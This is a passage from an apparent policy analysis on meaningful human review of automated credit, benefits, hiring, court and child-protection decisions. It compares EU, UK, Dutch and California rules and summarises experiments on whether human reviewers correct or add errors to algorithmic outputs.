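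Article 86 is closer to an individual right. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated, so it partly answers Metikoš's objection that a genuine human review can leave people without an explanation. An applicant whose file an underwriter read carefully could still ask what part the score played.

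The act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore probably not cover Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's logic trees. This gap is important because some of the worst automated benefits decisions came from quite simple programs like these.

The duties on credit and benefits systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant refused credit in the EU has to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

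### The criteria side by side

The British and Dutch guidance and the California regulations describe a person who takes part in individual decisions, while the AI Act's requirements concern someone who oversees a system.

| | Knowledge | Authority | Information | Time | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | System's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum | How the person took part |
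| Dutch guidance | Adequate knowledge of AI | Genuine power to override | All relevant factors, including ones the software ignored | Suitable timing and a manageable workload | Written policies; monitoring of override rates |
| California privacy regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Power to make or change the decision | Output and other relevant information | No minimum | No specific record of the review |
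| EU AI Act | Competence, training and ability to interpret the output | Authority to oversee; ability to disregard the output | Enough to understand and monitor the system | No minimum | System logs for at least six months |

Laws and regulators agree most on authority, which is also the requirement the employee most clearly fails to meet. They offer the least guidance on time. A fixed minimum would be a poor rule, because some files need ten seconds and others an hour. But a lender knows how many files it gives each person, so it could at least be required to show that a typical file fits into the time available. Guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls on organisations to allow "appropriate and sufficient time for review", which is consistent with such a requirement but doesn't specify an amount of time.

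Record-keeping requirements also differ. The AI Act's logs might show that the software produced a score at 10:14 and the employee confirmed the refusal at 10:16, but they need not show what the employee read or thought. Under the British draft, the lender should record how the person was involved, which would be more useful in a dispute like the one over Uber's Krakow team. However, a "file reviewed" box that is filled in automatically would not show that anyone had reviewed the file.

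The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) also defines the aim of oversight differently, calling it meaningful if a person's active involvement "improves the quality of the decisions". By this standard, a lender could give its employee the whole file, an hour and full authority, and still fail if the employee's overrides were no better than chance. The test works well for a whole process but less well for a single refusal, which a reviewer may rightly confirm. The lender would also need to know which refused applicants would have repaid, which it normally can't observe because they never got the loan.

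### What regulators have found in practice

The best recent evidence of how organisations apply these definitions comes from recruitment. The ICO examined employers' use of automated hiring tools and reported its findings in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers believed that the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

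Meaningful human involvement was usually missing for the lowest-ranked candidates. In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates' applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though decisions about the green candidates had meaningful human involvement.

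An average review time would hide this, as it can with medical claims, so an inspector should look at the rejections separately.

Surveys give a more reassuring picture, but they rely on what organisations say about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they checked the outputs. The survey figures also include systems that do not make decisions about people.

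According to figures in the ICO's assessment, 75% of British financial firms used AI in 2024, and 55% of their applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The assessment infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own findings on recruitment suggest that organisations' descriptions of human involvement are not reliable enough to support this inference. If financial firms count a system as human-reviewed whenever somebody has to click, the 2% figure could be far too low.

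In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO also cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they had fully automated rejections. The new British law may allow this if employers provide the safeguards. An employer whose managers reject candidates marked red without properly reviewing them probably doesn't realise that it owes those candidates safeguards too.

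The AP was similarly concerned that human intervention at the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, was not always meaningful after its software had selected someone, or that the agency could not yet show that it was.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, as Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reported on 3 December 2026. When national authorities inspect employers, they will be able to compare the employers' descriptions of human review with what managers do when a candidate gets a low score.

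## Experiments on whether reviewers correct automated decisions

An inspector can find out whether a manager opened a rejected candidate's application, but it is harder to tell whether that led to a better decision. A reviewer who reads every file will catch some of the software's mistakes but also reverse some correct results. Experiments with lending, welfare and hiring staff show both effects, and the second is sometimes larger.

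### When review adds errors

Suppose software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct results. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduced. Review lowers the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means e·d must be larger than (1 − e)·f.

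If e = 10%, d = 40% and f = 5%, the software makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer corrects 400 of them. But the reviewer also reverses 450 of the 9,000 correct decisions, so errors rise from 1,000 to 1,050. The reviewer increases errors despite leaving 95% of the correct decisions alone, because there are nine correct decisions for every wrong one. For the reviewer to add no net errors, f would have to fall to about 4.4%.

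More accurate software is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the software is wrong in only 2% of 10,000 cases, the same reviewer corrects 80 of the 200 mistakes but adds 490 new ones.

But some errors do more harm than others. If all 10,000 decisions are refusals, the reviewer corrects 400 wrong refusals and approves 450 people who should have been refused. Review is then worthwhile if a wrong refusal does at least 1.125 times as much harm as a wrong approval. That seems likely for a benefit that pays somebody's rent. A lender may consider a wrong approval worse, because a default can cost it most of the loan, while a wrong refusal costs it only the profit on the loan. The lender and the applicant can therefore disagree about whether review is worthwhile even if they agree on how accurate the reviewer is.

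Now suppose the reviewer sees only refusals that people appeal. If 20% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the correctly refused appeal, the reviewer gets 200 wrong decisions and 450 correct ones. At the same d and f, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and adds about 22, so the total falls to about 942. Appeals help because the files they send to the reviewer are more likely to contain a mistake. But 800 wrongly refused people never appeal, so even a perfect reviewer would not reach them. The reversal rate would be about 16%, but readers could not work out d, f or e from it, just as they cannot from the rates that platforms publish.

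These experiments require a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the right answer is often in doubt in hiring, where the overseer has to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and the software company's statistical measure of fairness may not match EU discrimination law. Researchers avoid this problem by using questions with settled answers or by waiting to see what happens to people.

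### Tests with known answers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance under the federal SNAP programme. The researchers gave them 45 difficult questions about the programme's rules, and 94 of them saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the participant.

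Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the answers right. Those whose suggestions were 96–100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. But on easy questions, which caseworkers normally answered best, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. This is automation bias, since many of them would have answered correctly without the chatbot.

The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. They scored about 76% with suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, so they must have answered at least a fifth of the questions wrongly when the correct answer was on the screen. That implies an f of 20% or more, far above the 5% in the example. Real reviewers would probably do better, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and only about half the questions resembled the caseworkers' daily work. In their jobs, these caseworkers advise applicants rather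 than decide their claims.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt claims in Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants respond. If a defendant doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor after its staff check the paperwork. They have about four minutes per case. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests for such rulings in a random sample, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment.

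The researchers trained 66 law students to review such cases and gave them up to ten minutes for each. Some worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passage from the file. The assistant made the students 6% more accurate and 26% faster on the average requirement. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most.

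The published figures also allow a comparison between review and approving every claim, which is close to what the court did. In each group, 11 of 204 reviews involved a defect serious enough to bar judgment, so approving every claim would have produced 11 errors. The unaided students caught eight defects but wrongly rejected about 35 sound claims, for roughly 38 errors. With the assistant, they caught nine and wrongly rejected about 17, for roughly 19 errors.

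Approving every claim would therefore have produced fewer errors than either group made. It would still be a bad way to run a court, because a wrong judgment can lead to seized wages, while a company whose sound claim is rejected has probably only lost some time. The unaided review is worthwhile if a wrong judgment is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong rejection, and the assisted review if it is more than about twice as harmful. These ratios are rough because they are based on only 11 defects.

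#### Discriminatory recommendations

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and is described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to repay. In 2023 they asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose an employee or borrower from each of 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

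About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

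Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, a preference that disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet participants often ignored the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. They still followed it often enough to pass on its discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

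Discrimination is difficult to correct partly because it is hard to see in a single file. If the AI prefers a man with a slightly better interview to a woman with a slightly higher income, the recommendation may be reasonable. The bias becomes visible only across hundreds of choices, which an individual reviewer cannot compare.

In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants chose three people to interview from four equally qualified candidates and one other. They received recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

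Gaudeul and colleagues note that earlier research had found that people rely on advice more selectively. In experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, for example, people relied more on advice that matched a negative stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

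Reviewers may also become less attentive as the software improves. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 recruiters assessed 44 résumés with AI of different quality. Those with the low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters. If this holds elsewhere, d falls along with e, and reviewers of very accurate software will miss a larger share of its few mistakes.

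### Results from real workplaces

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on lending that varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Tian Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made the results worse.

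Overrides were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent. Showing evaluators those reasons did not make them disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. They reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. In the formula, d rose while f stayed low.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender to small businesses. The company had let an AI model decide alone for about two years, then brought back loan officers in 2023. An officer now reads the model's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing about 61% of them.

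The loan officers' decisions earned an estimated average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model. But the officers lowered the profit on about 43% of the loans. They added more profit when their notes contained information the model did not have, such as a son's willingness to help repay. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

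The average gain is less certain than it looks because it came mainly from larger loans, and the researchers assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the smaller loans the model had recommended. In the slides for ABFER's *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a discussant calls this the most troubling assumption. The company also could not keep data on rejected applications, so the researchers could not count applicants whom an officer wrongly refused.

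People without such help can do worse than software. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by machines defaulted 6.8% less often than those underwritten by people. The difference was larger when the loan was complex or the underwriter's interests conflicted with the lender's.

#### Child protection

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from child protection offices, which must decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of American social workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for some families but not others. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families than before.

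The social workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to discuss recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this finding is weaker than the first because legal and practical obstacles kept the researchers from testing a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. The trial also gave software to people who were already making the decisions, whereas a review requirement usually adds a person to an automated process.

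A few years earlier, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had created an accidental test of overrides by sometimes miscalculating the risk scores shown to staff who answered calls about children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the faulty scores with the correct ones.

When the software marked a case for mandatory investigation, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. They still investigated only 66% of these cases, and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. Staff were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests staff had recognised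 real risks.

These staff still overrode the software even though they needed approval to do so, but they might have overridden more mistakes without that requirement. Most of the faults were small, and a "correct" score was only what the software should have calculated. A worker could have good reasons to depart from it, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so the 66% and 57% cannot be used directly as error rates in the formula.

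Other staff have used scores in unintended ways. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave staff at public employment offices predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, hoping they would do more for those at risk of long-term unemployment. The staff believed the predictions and changed their behaviour, but not by doing more for this group. In college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found that arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions barely affected experts' decisions.

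### What made reviewers better

Reviewers seem to need information that did not pass through the software. The Allegheny staff had heard the phone call and could look up the family's records, so an error in the score did not affect the information they had from those sources. They had also learned the job before the county introduced the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would spot mistakes as well, and this will matter more as experienced staff retire.

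Explanations have had mixed results. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators decided better when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. The difference may lie in what the reviewer can check. A reviewer can verify a quotation from the file in a few seconds, but cannot tell from a general account of the algorithm whether it is wrong in a particular case.

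Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the software's advice shows how the advice influences them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants decided whether an applicant was creditworthy before they saw any AI advice, a common design in such experiments. A lender that recorded its staff's decisions before and after they saw the score could see how often the score led them to give up a correct judgement. Deciding first may also help people hold on to their own opinion, but that needs a separate test.

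The professionals in the European experiment complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Incentives had mixed effects at the Chinese lender, which began in July 2024 to judge its officers partly on defaults. Their local knowledge then added more to profits, but their reluctance to trust the model also did more damage.

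Smaller workloads ought to help, though the direct evidence is modest. In the busiest hours, the Chinese officers' contribution to profit was lower by only about 0.2% of the amount lent. They had half an hour with each applicant, so extra cases may do much more harm to the work of a court clerk who has four minutes for each.

Agencies can give reviewers fewer files by sending them only the suspicious ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a language model that checks caseworkers' benefit calculations before payment. It assumes that 80% of the model's flags are real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. Out of 1,000 flags, reviewers would correct 640 errors. Even if they wrongly changed half of the 200 files flagged by mistake, errors would fall by 540. The law students with an AI assistant caught 82% of the most serious defects,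 which gives some support to the assumption about reviewers, but an agency would have to test it on its own staff.

A lender could test its reviewers by mixing files with known answers into their normal work. Suppose it adds 100 wrong refusals and 900 correct ones over a month, and the reviewers correct 40 of the wrong refusals and reverse 45 of the correct ones. The share of wrong refusals they correct (d) is then 40%, and the share of correct refusals they reverse (f) is 5%. At this error rate, they add slightly more mistakes than they remove. The planted errors would have to be clear, such as arrears that belong to somebody else, and reviewers would probably do worse on subtler mistakes.

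### Green's critique and the case for review

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, because a human reviewer gives a false sense of security. The agency and the software company can also blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and little time, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*.

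Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would also have a say before the agency went ahead.

The child protection results partly answer the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, since they show that trained staff with their own information sometimes can. But those staff had a phone call, a file and, in the trial, a team to talk to, so the results do not justify a law that merely requires a person to be involved. Under Green's demand for evidence, an agency could rely on reviewers who had shown that they could do the job.

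Another reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, treats fairness as partly a matter of accountability and empathy. A claimant who has lost a benefit may want to explain what happened to somebody who can understand it, and to hear reasons from a person who is accountable for them. A hearing can offer this even if the official confirms the decision. It also matters to people's dignity that the state does not treat them only as data.

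The argument applies much better to a review in which the person is heard than to one in which the reviewer only signs off on the decision. A doctor who refuses a claim in 1.2 seconds has not listened to the patient and could not give reasons beyond those in the software. Accountability also suffers, as Green argues, if the reviewer is blamed for a formula that only senior managers can change.

Officials may misjudge how much human involvement matters to claimants. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than other people were. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic guess.
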